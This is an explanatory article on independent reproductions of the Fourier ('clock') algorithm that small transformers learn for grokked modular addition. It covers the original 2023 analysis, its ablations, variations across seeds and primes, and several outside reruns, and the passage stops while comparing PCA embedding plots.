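# Independent reproductions of the Fourier mechanism for grokked modular addition

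## Background: modular addition, grokking and what counts as a reproduction

Modular addition is addition that wraps around: once a sum reaches a fixed number p, the count starts again from 0. Small neural networks can learn it, and researchers have an unusually detailed account of how they do so. Nanda, Chan and colleagues reported in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (January 2023) that a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) solves the task by turning numbers into angles and adding the angles with trigonometry. They also proposed measurements that track this mechanism as it develops, before the network's test scores improve. Other researchers have since rerun the experiment, rebuilt it with different networks and disputed parts of the explanation.

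### The task

The expression (a + b) mod p means the remainder when a + b is divided by p. Clocks add hours with p = 12, so five hours after 8 o'clock is 1 o'clock (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023, *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*). For p = 5, all the sums fit in a small table.

| a + b mod 5 | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
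| a = 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| a = 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| a = 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| a = 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

There are only p × p possible input pairs (a, b). Nanda and colleagues used p = 113, which gives 12,769 pairs. They trained on 30% of them, about 3,800, and tested on the rest. A network that gets every test pair right has no untried inputs left to fail on, which is almost never true in machine learning. Researchers can also use the full grid to write down the network's behaviour exactly and analyse it as a function of a and b.

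The training set can still leak slightly into the test set, because 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 have the same answer and a network that has memorised one can get the other right. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that at the end of memorisation their network answered the training pairs and their mirror images perfectly and failed on everything else.

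### Grokking as Power and colleagues found it

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) gave the name "grokking" to a long delay between fitting the training data and performing well on unseen data. The group, then at OpenAI, had presented an earlier version, *Grokking* (2021), at a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They wrote out tables for a dozen operations, most of them arithmetic modulo 97 and the rest on permutations of five objects, hid part of each table, and trained a two-layer transformer to predict the hidden entries. The network received every number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 3 lies between 2 and 4.

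Their best-known graph shows a network trained on half of the division table modulo 97. The network answered the training questions almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the hidden half until about step 100,000, and it took close to a million steps to get that half right. Division is closely related to addition. Because 97 is prime, every non-zero number modulo 97 is a power of one fixed number, so dividing two of them amounts to subtracting their exponents modulo 96. The two tasks are equivalent for a network that receives the numbers only as arbitrary symbols.

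The delay depends heavily on the settings. On permutations, with 25 to 30% of the table used for training, removing a further 1% of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. With plenty of data, the training and test curves rose more or less together, so there was little delay. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each training step, more than halved the data the network needed compared with most other interventions that Power and colleagues tried. Yet their headline division run used no weight decay, whereas Nanda and colleagues got no grokking on modular addition without weight decay or some other restraint on the network. Any explanation of the jump that relies on weight decay has to account for this discrepancy.

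Pearce and colleagues call grokking a contingent phenomenon. They trained over a thousand models on a simpler task with sequences of 1s and 0s. With too little weight decay, the models only memorised the training data. More weight decay produced the familiar delay before generalisation. Increasing it further removed the delay, because training and test loss fell together, and at the highest levels the models learned nothing. A rerun that shows no delay may therefore just have the wrong amount of data or weight decay. Outside these toy tasks, the effect is usually weaker. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports it on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but in a slightly non-standard set-up and mostly in less dramatic form.

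Power and colleagues also briefly examined the output weights of a network trained on modular addition. They projected the weights into two dimensions, drew a line from each number to the number 8 further on, and found a ring. The structure was clearer in networks trained with weight decay. The ring was the first clue to the network's algorithm, though they did not work out the algorithm from it.

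### The parts of the network

The 2023 transformer takes three symbols as input (a, b and an equals sign) and outputs its answer at the equals sign. Each number enters as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks which number it is. The embedding matrix converts this vector into a list of 128 learned values, which start out random. Each number from 0 to 112 has its own list.

Attention then carries information from the positions of a and b to the equals sign. An attention head gives each position a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes on the weighted average. If attention is uniform, the weights are equal and the result is a plain average. Learned attention weights depend on a and b, so a head can multiply a value computed from both numbers by information carried over from one of them.

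The result goes into the MLP (short for multilayer perceptron), here a single layer of 512 neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies ReLU, a rule that keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with 0. Finally the unembedding turns the neurons' output into 113 logits, one score for each candidate answer c, and the highest score wins. Nanda and colleagues found that a shortcut connection around the MLP made no difference to accuracy, which leaves a short formula for the last stretch:

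logits ≈ W_U · W_out · ReLU(W_in · x)

Here x is the vector at the equals sign after attention, W_in and W_out are the weights into and out of the neurons, and W_U is the unembedding. ReLU is the only nonlinear step in this formula. Some later studies omit attention. For example, He and colleagues add the two embeddings and feed the sum into a ReLU layer.

A number called the seed determines the random weights that training starts from. Training then adjusts them to lower the loss, a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. At the settings of Nanda and colleagues (learning rate 0.001, weight decay 1), the usual implementation of weight decay also shrinks every weight by 0.1% at each step, so a weight decays towards zero unless the updates that lower the loss keep restoring it.

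### Waves on the numbers 0 to p − 1

Each coordinate of the embedding has one value for each number a from 0 to p − 1. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites any such list of p values as a sum of waves. The waves of frequency k are cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), which complete k cycles as a goes once around the circle of numbers mod p.

Frequencies k and p − k count as one. At a whole number a,

cos(2π(p − k)a/p) = cos(2πa − 2πka/p) = cos(2πka/p),

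because 2πa is a whole number of turns. The sine only changes sign. For an odd prime p this leaves (p − 1)/2 distinct frequencies: 2 for p = 5, and 56 for p = 113. A cosine and a sine for each of them, plus one constant, make exactly p building blocks, and those are enough to rebuild any list of p values.

"Sparse in the Fourier basis" means that only a few of the Fourier components have coefficients far from zero. With p = 5, the list 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 is sparse in this basis because it is a single cosine of frequency 1. The list 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 is not, even though most of its entries are zero, because it needs the constant and the cosines of both frequencies. The full set of components can rebuild any list, so the finding about a trained network's weights is that a handful of components nearly suffice.

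Sparsity in Fourier frequencies can hold for a network as a whole or for each neuron, and the two are easily confused. In the main network of Nanda and colleagues, the embedding as a whole was sparse and relied on only a few frequencies, called the key frequencies. In the 512-neuron network that He and colleagues trained with p = 23, each neuron had a single frequency, but the neurons together covered all 11 available frequencies, so the network as a whole was not sparse.

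What makes waves useful for addition is a pair of identities from school trigonometry. With w = 2πk/p,

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

If the embedding supplies the sines and cosines of wa and wb separately, these formulas give the sine and cosine of w(a + b). This handles the reduction modulo p automatically, because adding p to the sum adds k full turns to the angle. With p = 5 and k = 1, the number 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. These add to 504°, which is the same direction as 144°, the angle for 2, and 3 + 4 is 2 modulo 5. But the formulas require products such as cos(wa) cos(wb), and a network built mainly from weighted sums needs some way to compute them. Attention and ReLU are the candidates, and much of the later argument is about what they do.

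### Four kinds of check

The terms for repeating someone's result are unhelpful here. In 2020 the computing society ACM swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*). A separate team now reproduces a result by using the original team's code and materials, and replicates it by building everything independently. Nanda and colleagues released a code notebook and checkpoints, which are saved copies of a network's weights, so outsiders could check the work in ways that neither term covers.

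Re-analysing a released checkpoint is the least demanding kind of reproduction. It tests whether Nanda and colleagues interpreted that one network correctly, but not whether training again would produce the same mechanism. Rerunning the released code with new seeds does test that and guards against a lucky run, but any bug in the code would remain.

Reimplementing a method from the paper avoids inheriting bugs from the original code and tests whether the written description is good enough to work from. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019) reserves the term "independent reproducibility" for work done without the original authors' code. This approach has its own small hazards. For example, the 2023 paper misprints the cosine identity where it first describes the algorithm, but gives it correctly some pages later.

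The remaining option is to change the set-up by using another prime, architecture or operation. *Position* (2026), a paper on why a science of AI must study training, explains why this is needed. Researchers who identify a circuit in the language model GPT-2 Small typically do not know whether it exists in GPT-2 Medium, in a model trained from another seed or earlier in training. A positive result in a changed set-up is strong evidence that the finding is general. A negative result is harder to interpret, because the original finding may be wrong or may just not apply to the new set-up. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) describes a similar trade-off in what authors share. If they share only a written description, a reproduction is a strong test of the result's generality but a weak test of the exact result. If they also share code and data, the reverse is true.

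*The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) distinguishes getting the same outcome from reaching the same conclusion. For the Fourier mechanism, the conclusion usually matters more. Key frequencies differ from seed to seed, so a second network is not expected to use the same ones.

Checks also differ in how independent they are of the original team. Nanda and colleagues varied seeds, depth, data and primes themselves, which is good evidence of robustness, but they were testing their own idea. The work of Pearce and colleagues at Google falls between this and a fully independent check, since they thank Nanda for help with their article.

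### Three claims that can come apart

The 2023 paper makes claims about features, the algorithm and training, and a reproduction can confirm one while casting doubt on another. The claim about features is that sines and cosines at a few frequencies appear in trained networks. The claim about the algorithm is that the network combines those waves through the identities above. The claim about training is that this mechanism grows while test performance is still poor, and that weight decay then removes the memorised answers.

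Periodic features are the easiest part of the mechanism to confirm, since a Fourier transform of the weights is enough, but for the same reason they are the weakest evidence. Pearce and colleagues found a small model, trained without weight decay, that began to generalise and then switched to memorising with periodic embeddings, so finding such embeddings does not establish that a model has learned the general solution.

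Evidence for an algorithm has to come from deeper inside the network. Researchers fit the proposed formula to the neurons and logits, or they ablate (remove or replace) part of the computation and check whether performance drops. Even a good fit may be consistent with more than one procedure, because different procedures can use the same waves. These tests do not require grokking. He et al. ran most of their experiments on the complete table, with no examples held out, so those runs could not have shown a delay before generalisation.

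The account of training is the most contested of the three. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studied ReLU networks without attention, whose input weights were close to square waves, jumping between two values instead of curving. Some of these networks had trained on data with so many wrong labels that they scored 0.40%. The researchers extracted the phases of the waves (how far each is shifted along the circle), built idealised networks from them, and got 95.8%. They conclude that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already present. This conclusion may be a little strong, since the researchers supplied the clean wave shapes themselves. The result shows that the phases held the needed information, but it is less clear that the trained networks could use it.

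*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) accepts that the Fourier waves are present and important for generalisation, and examines why training produces them. Fourier features can represent modular addition, but this does not mean that training must discover them. In the explanation offered by He and colleagues, frequencies compete inside each neuron and the one with the best start wins. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* objects that their analysis breaks the weights into Fourier waves from the outset, and so presupposes that waves are the right thing to look for.

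## The original result: a trigonometric algorithm in a one-layer transformer

Nanda and colleagues analysed a one-layer transformer with four attention heads. They trained it on 30% of the pairs for p = 113, using AdamW, a standard optimiser that applies weight decay separately from the loss. Training ran for 40,000 epochs (full passes through the training data), each a single step on the whole training set. The network fitted its training pairs early, but its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs.

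*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022), the first write-up of the project, explains the choice of 40,000 epochs. The run continued to 50,000, but around epoch 43,000 the network began to attend to the equals sign, which it had ignored until then. Nanda and Lieberum did not understand why, so they analysed a copy saved before that change.

### The algorithm step by step

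Write w for 2πk/113, where k is one of the key frequencies. The network goes through the same steps for each k in parallel.

1. The embedding supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). This takes no calculation, because the network can simply store the right values for each number.
2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply these values in pairs and combine the products, by the addition identities, into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)).
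3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).
4. The unembedding adds up these cosines over all the key frequencies.

Step 2 is the difficult part because it multiplies two factors that both depend on the input. Step 3 also involves multiplication, but it is much easier because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for a given c. The weights can store them, so the step is an ordinary weighted sum.

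The logits therefore have the form

logit(c) ≈ Σₖ Aₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

with one positive coefficient Aₖ for each key frequency. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, which is true of exactly one candidate. One can picture a hand on a dial that turns forward by the angle for a, forward again by the angle for b, and back by the angle for c. It ends where it started only if c is the right answer. Nanda and colleagues named this procedure Fourier multiplication, and later researchers call it the clock algorithm.

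### A worked example

The key frequencies of the main network were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For a = 50 and b = 80, the sum is 130, so the correct answer modulo 113 is 17.

At frequency 14, the number 50 is 14 × 50 = 700 steps around a circle of 113 steps, which is step 22 after removing whole turns, or about 70°. The number 80 is at step 103, or about 328°. Adding the two steps gives 125, or step 12 after removing another whole turn, which is the position of the number 17. The positions also match at the other four frequencies, but at different places on the circle.

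The table shows each frequency's contribution to four candidate answers if all the coefficients Aₖ equal 1.

| Frequency k | c = 17 (correct) | c = 18 | c = 25 | c = 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

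The column for 25 shows why one frequency is not enough in practice. Frequency 14 alone ranks 17 above 25, but only by 1 to 0.998, and a network would need enormous weights to turn so small a gap into a confident answer. Frequency 35 is near its minimum at 25, so adding it widens the gap. The answer 33 scores high on both frequencies, but frequency 52 lowers its total with a cosine of −0.65 (an appendix to the 2023 paper incorrectly gives −0.56). With all five waves, the strongest wrong answers are 33 and 1, both at 2.59, and the correct answer leads by 2.41.

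The same principle applies even though the actual coefficients are not equal. In the network's units, they are about 42 to 45 for waves 14, 35 and 41, and about 63 to 67 for waves 42 and 52.

### Waves in the embedding and in the output weights

Nanda and colleagues offer four lines of evidence that the trained network works this way. The first is periodicity. When they took the Fourier transform of the embedding matrix, only 6 of the 56 frequencies had non-negligible components. A matrix with no periodic structure would have components of roughly equal size at all 56. Five of the six also appeared in the neurons and the logits. The sixth was frequency 31, and Nanda and Lieberum write that they do not know why the embedding includes it.

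The output weights provide the second, stronger line of evidence, because they show what the network does with the waves. Multiplying W_U by W_out gives the neuron-logit map, a table with 113 rows and 512 columns that records how strongly each neuron raises or lowers each candidate answer's logit. A table of these dimensions could contain up to 113 independent patterns, but this one contains about ten: a cosine and a sine in c for each of the five key frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues rebuilt the table from only those ten patterns, the error was under 0.55% of the table's overall magnitude.

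Each of the ten patterns comes with a direction in the space of neurons, meaning a particular weighted sum of the 512 activations. The algorithm predicts what that sum should be. The direction paired with cos(wc) should carry cos(w(a + b)), and the one paired with sin(wc) should carry sin(w(a + b)). Nanda and colleagues computed the weighted sums for all 12,769 input pairs and broke each into Fourier components. For the cosine at frequency 14 they found

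44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb),

which is very nearly 44.1 cos(w(a + b)). The two coefficients did not have to come out almost equal and opposite, and it is hard to see why they would if the network were doing something unrelated to the identity.

They scored such approximations by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), the share of a quantity's variation that a formula accounts for. For each of the ten directions, a single term in a + b explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variation. The full logit formula, with only five fitted coefficients, explained 95% of the variation in about 1.4 million logits.

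### Neurons and attention heads

The third line of evidence comes from individual neurons. Nanda and colleagues tried to describe each one by a degree-2 polynomial in the waves of a single key frequency. In the version Nanda and Lieberum give, the polynomial consists of a constant, the four waves cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), and the four products of a wave in a with a wave in b. It therefore has nine coefficients to fit a neuron's behaviour on 12,769 inputs. For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), such a polynomial explained over 85% of the variance.

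The neurons also fall into groups by frequency, and each group affects the logits mainly through its own frequency. For example, the 44 neurons assigned to frequency 14 act almost entirely through the cosine and sine of that frequency. Some of the remaining 79 neurons probably belong to a cluster that Nanda and Lieberum describe as always on, meaning that ReLU leaves their values unchanged. The two were not sure what the network uses these neurons for.

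The attention heads are more intricate, but they show one way in which a network can multiply. The equals sign is the same in every example, so the score a head gives to the number a depends on a alone and amounts to a table with 113 entries. In each head, that table is close to a wave at one frequency. The heads pay almost no attention to the equals sign itself, so the weight on a depends only on the difference between the scores of a and b. It comes out close to

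A = 0.5 + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)) + β(sin(wa) − sin(wb)),

a formula that explains between 97.9% and 99.1% of the variance in the four heads.

Now let V(a) stand for what the head carries over from the position of a. Its output is A·V(a) + (1 − A)·V(b), which can be rearranged as

½(V(a) + V(b)) + (A − ½)(V(a) − V(b)).

If V also contains cos(wa) at the same frequency, the second part includes α(cos(wa) − cos(wb))². Expanding the square gives −2α cos(wa) cos(wb), a multiple of one of the products needed for the addition identity.

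Only two of the four heads work like this, one at frequency 35 and one at frequency 52. The other two both attend at frequency 42, with opposite signs, and carry almost identical values. Their products cancel, leaving a plain sum of V(a) and V(b). Nanda and colleagues suggest that these heads act as amplifiers, since weight decay keeps the embedding small. If they are right about the heads, attention supplies no products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42, and the ReLU neurons must compute them.

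### Removing parts of the finished network

The fourth line of evidence comes from replacing or deleting parts of the computation and measuring the loss again, because a formula can fit a network's activations closely and still omit a small part that the network depends on. Before any changes, the test loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.99998% on the right answer. Guessing evenly among the 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73.

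| Change to the network | Test loss afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons by their fitted polynomials | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the terms in a + b in the neurons | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits by the fitted five-cosine formula | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the key-frequency components of the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
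| Delete the ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

The last two rows give the most informative comparison. Keeping only ten of the 512 dimensions of the neurons' activations slightly improved the network's performance, while deleting those ten made it worse than guessing. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies from the logits also raised the loss sharply, but deleting any one of the other 51 did no harm.

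Several of the replacements lowered the loss, which Nanda and colleagues emphasize. Keeping only 40 of the 12,769 Fourier components of the logits cut the loss by 70%. The loss was almost zero to begin with, so the probability of the right answer barely changed. Still, removing nearly all the components did no damage, which means the discarded ones were at best noise. Nanda and colleagues later turned this ablation and its opposite into two progress measures, restricted loss and excluded loss.

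These ablations are good evidence that the finished network depends on waves in a + b at five frequencies. They are weaker evidence about step 2 of the algorithm, because they all act on the neurons or on something after them. Swapping a neuron for its polynomial doesn't show how the neuron came to have that shape. The most direct test of an earlier part of the network used a straight line in place of the curved function that turns attention scores into weights. This lowered the test loss from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.12 × 10⁻⁷, which supports the explanation of how the heads multiply.

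### Other seeds, primes and architectures

Nanda worked out the algorithm in one network. Chan then examined whether other networks used it, starting with four more runs of the same setup that differed only in their seeds.

| Seed | Key frequencies | Test loss | Loss without key frequencies | Loss with only key frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | 2.07 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
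| 2 | 40, 44, 53 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 11 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 | 2.05 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.7 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 | 2.33 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.8 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

The network trained from each seed used three or four key frequencies, compared with five in the main network, and no two runs had the same set. The other results closely matched those of the main network. A single term in a + b explained between 92.7% and 99.3% of the variance in each relevant direction, and the ablations had the same effects. The mechanism therefore did not depend on one particular seed, although five networks is a small sample.

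The next checks changed the setup. The right-hand column gives the share of the variance in the logits that the sum of cosines explains.

| Setup | Runs | Key frequencies per run | Logit FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 53 | 5 | 3–4 | 88.5–98.2% |
| p = 109 | 5 | 4–5 | 95.2–98.5% |
| Two layers | 5 | 3–5 | 84.0–91.8% |
| 40–70% of pairs for training | 4 | 3–5 | 91.2–99.0% |
| 80% of pairs | 1 | 2 | 63.9% |
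| 90% of pairs | 1 | 4 | 98.6% |
| Dropout 0.5 | 3 | 5–7 | 86.1–89.4% |
| Dropout 0.2 | 3 | 8–9 | 71.3–74.2% |

The fits were almost the same for a nearby prime. At p = 53 they were a little more variable, and Nanda and colleagues had to raise the weight decay from 1 to 5 before the networks generalised. They also trained networks with p = 401, which generalised at once, but their table of fits omits that prime. The fits were worse for the five two-layer networks. Three of these also had test losses between 0.0175 and 0.065, roughly 70,000 to 270,000 times that of the main network, so they had probably not reached as clean a solution.

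The run with 80% of the data is the exception. It solved the task, with a test loss of 5.83 × 10⁻⁷, but more than a third of the variation in its logits lies outside the formula. Only two frequencies, 38 and 41, counted as key. Two equal cosines at those frequencies give the right answer the highest score, 2, but the closest wrong answer scores 1.85, so the network may well have used something else as well. The directions in the neurons looked normal, with an average of 94.1% of their variance explained. The runs with 70% and 90% of the data fitted almost perfectly, which makes a systematic effect of the amount of data unlikely, but one run at each setting is too few to tell.

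Dropout restrains a network by switching off a random share of its neurons at each training step. With dropout in place of weight decay, the networks used more frequencies and spread their embeddings far more evenly across them. The Gini coefficient measures this concentration, from 0 when all frequencies are equally strong to near 1 when a few dominate. The embeddings scored 0.19 to 0.26, against 0.55 to 0.80 for the other networks in the table. Nanda and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that these runs needed longer training and that dropout forces a network to keep spare copies of its computation.

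They conclude from these runs that every network which generalised under weight decay implements "some variation" of Fourier multiplication. That is a fair description of most of the runs in the table, but it fits the run with 80% of the data only if "variation" is read quite broadly.

Nanda and Lieberum also mention in a footnote that a friend had independently come up with the algorithm while exploring grokking. That would be the earliest independent confirmation, but they give no details to check.

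### How ReLU neurons multiply

In the abstract of their 2023 paper, an oral presentation at ICLR, Nanda and colleagues write that they "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm. An outside reader who worked through the paper and its code objected, in the notes *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model*, that the analysis of the output weights shows only that a + b is present by the end of the network. This was already known, because a network with perfect accuracy must contain the sum in some form. The reader doubted whether the evidence showed how the network combines a and b, and could not find the code behind the single-frequency fits to the neurons.

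The objection is right about step 2, because the findings leave open how the network gets from separate waves in a and b to waves in a + b. But it underestimates the other findings about the network's internals. High accuracy does not imply that a network represents the sum as cosines at five frequencies, or that everything else in the neurons can be removed.

A small case shows that ReLU can multiply at all. Let u and v each be either 1 or −1. Then ReLU(u + v) is 2 if both are 1, and 0 otherwise, and this equals

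½ + ½u + ½v + ½uv.

The neuron received only the sum u + v, yet its output contains the product uv. Something similar happens with waves. Nanda and Lieberum give the approximation

ReLU(0.5 + cos(wa) + cos(wb)) ≈ 0.71 + 0.695 cos(wa) + 0.695 cos(wb) + 0.43 cos(wa) cos(wb).

So a product appears, but along with a good deal else, and a single neuron comes nowhere near computing the addition identity. The first neuron in the main network illustrates the problem. Nanda and Lieberum fitted it with waves at frequency 42, and their formula explains over 90% of its variance. Rearranged with the addition identities, it reads

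109 − 39(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) − 76(sin(wa) + sin(wb)) − 24 cos(w(a + b)) + 36 sin(w(a + b)) + 14 cos(w(a − b)).

Only the two terms in a + b are useful for computing the answer. The waves in a alone and in b alone are about twice as strong, and there is also a term in a − b, which the algorithm doesn't use. These other terms must cancel when the output weights add up the neurons, and they mostly do. In the direction for the cosine at frequency 14, the remaining a − b term has a coefficient of about 0.5, compared with 44.1 for the a + b term.

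Explaining step 2 therefore requires showing why the unwanted parts of several hundred neurons cancel while the useful parts add up. The polynomials fitted to individual neurons do not explain this, and later researchers dispute whether degree-2 polynomials describe the neurons correctly. Nanda and Lieberum call the details of the multiplication "highly convoluted" and leave them to the appendices of their notebook. In a later review of the project, Nanda wrote that even this small model had details they did not fully understand.

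It is possible to build a ReLU layer that does the job in a transparent way. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) contains such a construction, which uses the fact that products can be obtained from squares. If C is cos(wa) + cos(wb) and S is sin(wa) + sin(wb), then

cos(w(a + b)) = ½(C² − S² − cos(2wa) − cos(2wb)).

Every term on the right is either the square of a sum or a wave in one number alone. The construction approximates each square with connected straight segments built from eight ReLU units, with an error of at most 1/49 on the range from −1 to 1. It needs 36p units in total, or 4,068 for p = 113. The trained network had 512 neurons, so its method must be more efficient, or at least less exact.

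In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out that the 2023 analysis describes the MLP's inputs and outputs but treats the layer between them as a black box. This criticism comes partly from the original team, since Chan is an author of both papers. Similarly, He and colleagues criticize earlier work in general for identifying neurons with a single frequency without fully explaining how they combine into a solution.

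## Reruns of the original setup by outside readers

Several people outside the original team have repeated the experiment with little or no change. Their results are in notebooks, blog posts and descriptions attached to downloadable models, apparently without peer review. The most detailed account is *Grokking Modular Addition* (Balcells, 2024). Balcells worked with Régis Schiavi at the Recurse Center, a retreat for programmers, and they followed an exercise from ARENA, a course that trains people for AI safety research.

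Others trained new networks with p = 113. Two public repositories, 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition* and *Grokking Modular Addition Transformer*, provide retrained copies of the transformer with all checkpoints. After reading Nanda's 2022 write-up, the blogger feifan trained 29 networks and described them in *Deconstructing Grokking*.

| Rerun | Code | Seeds | Key frequencies | Tests repeated | Tests left out |
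|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balcells | ARENA course code and a saved run | None new | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | Periodicity, neuron groups, ablations, losses during training | Ten output directions, Gini coefficient, other networks |
| 575-lab | Apparently its own | One seed, run twice | 21, 26, 34, 44; the other run added 6 | Periodicity of the embedding | Neurons, logits, ablations |
| *Grokking Modular Addition Transformer* | TransformerLens library | 999 for weights, 598 for data | 9, 33, 36, 38, 55 | Periodicity, neuron groups, restricted and excluded loss | Ten output directions, other ablations |
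| feifan | Apparently its author's own | 0–19 for weights, 0–5 for data | 12, 14, 19 (the top three in one network) | Periodicity, ablation of key frequencies | Output weights, restricted and excluded loss |

### A second look at the original network

Balcells and Schiavi re-analysed a single saved network and trained none of their own, which is the least demanding kind of check. Their notebook loads a run from McDougall, in *grokking_full_run_data*. This is almost certainly the main run of Nanda and colleagues, because it has the same length, the same five key frequencies and the same count of 433 well-explained neurons.

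Most of the ablations came out as expected. When Balcells removed the neurons of one key frequency at a time, the loss rose from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to between 0.0002 (frequency 14) and 0.024 (frequency 52). A loss of 0.024 is over 100,000 times the original, but it still corresponds to a probability of about 97.6% on the right answer. The network depends on its key frequencies collectively, but it can lose any one of them and still answer well. The clock algorithm predicts this, because the sum of the remaining four cosines still peaks only at the correct answer.

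The 79 neurons outside the five groups, which had puzzled Nanda and Lieberum, help only slightly. Balcells reduced the other 433 neurons to waves at their own frequencies, and the loss was tiny either way, at 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ with the 79 included and 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ without them.

Balcells read too much into the slight drop in loss from 2.0 to 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ by taking it as a good sign that the explanation was right. Nanda and colleagues saw a 3% rise after almost the same replacement and also regarded it as support. A second test is more persuasive. When Balcells kept only the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies in the logits, the loss fell by a factor of about 190.

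The notebook does not test how the ReLU neurons multiply, which is the step the 2023 paper explained least. Balcells reports that the ARENA materials describe their own explanation of this step as "handwavey". Balcells also admits to not fully understanding it and accepts it as a "small leap of faith".

### New networks, new frequencies

The retrained networks show that the original run was not a fluke. The p = 113 run that 575-lab released fitted its training data by epoch 136 and passed 90% test accuracy at epoch 10,017, very close to the original timing. In *Grokking Modular Addition Transformer*, the test loss began its sudden fall only at about epoch 13,300. Each network concentrated its embedding on four or five frequencies.

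575-lab also trained a network with p = 53 and a weight decay of 1, which passed 90% test accuracy at epoch 1,637. Nanda and colleagues had needed a weight decay of 5 at that prime. 575-lab may have needed less because it trained on half the addition table.

575-lab accidentally produced the most useful finding from these repositories when it trained two p = 113 networks with the same seed, settings and data split and got different results. The earlier network used five frequencies, while the released one used four. The earlier network's test accuracy was 99.84%, or about 14 wrong answers among 8,939 test pairs. 575-lab attributes the difference between the networks to rounding. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the last digits slightly, and 40,000 training steps can amplify these changes.

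The extra frequency in the earlier network was 6. In the released network, frequency 6 also began to grow, reaching 2.8% of the embedding's variance by epoch 9,000, but then shrank to 0.1%. Apparently, small differences between runs can change which frequencies survive, even with the same seed. A rerun of the original code with the original seed is therefore not a failed reproduction just because it finds other key frequencies.

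Seven of the 29 networks that feifan trained had not generalised when training stopped at 10,000 epochs. The time limit explains this better than chance, which was feifan's explanation. All seven were among the 25 networks trained on 30% of the pairs, and 575-lab's successful network at that setting took 17 epochs longer than feifan's limit. Networks generalised much sooner with more data. With the same two seeds, the network generalised at epoch 9,000 with 30% of the pairs, 2,500 with 40% and 300 with 70%.

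The blog post also reports that test accuracy rose to 17–20% before the jump, and feifan suggests that the networks may already have learned the algorithm by then. But memorisation alone could also lift the score well above chance, because about 30% of the test pairs are mirror images of training pairs, (b, a) for (a, b). Telling the two explanations apart would require scoring the mirrored pairs separately.

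Some of the reported numbers are inconsistent. feifan gives a test loss of 0.15 to 0.17 before the jump, when accuracy is at most 20%. If the loss is the usual cross-entropy, this is impossible. A wrong answer means that the model gave the right one a probability of at most one half, for a loss of at least 0.69, so with 80% of answers wrong the average loss is at least 0.55. *Grokking Modular Addition Transformer* lists about 2.5 million parameters, but the layer sizes it describes imply roughly 226,000. Neither error affects the mechanism, but both suggest that nobody checked these pages closely.

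### Looking for the circle

feifan and 575-lab got different results when they plotted embeddings with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, and is commonly used to draw high-dimensional embeddings in two dimensions. feifan's plots showed a clear circle after training, while 575-lab's looked like shapeless clouds at every stage, even for a network with perfect test accuracy.

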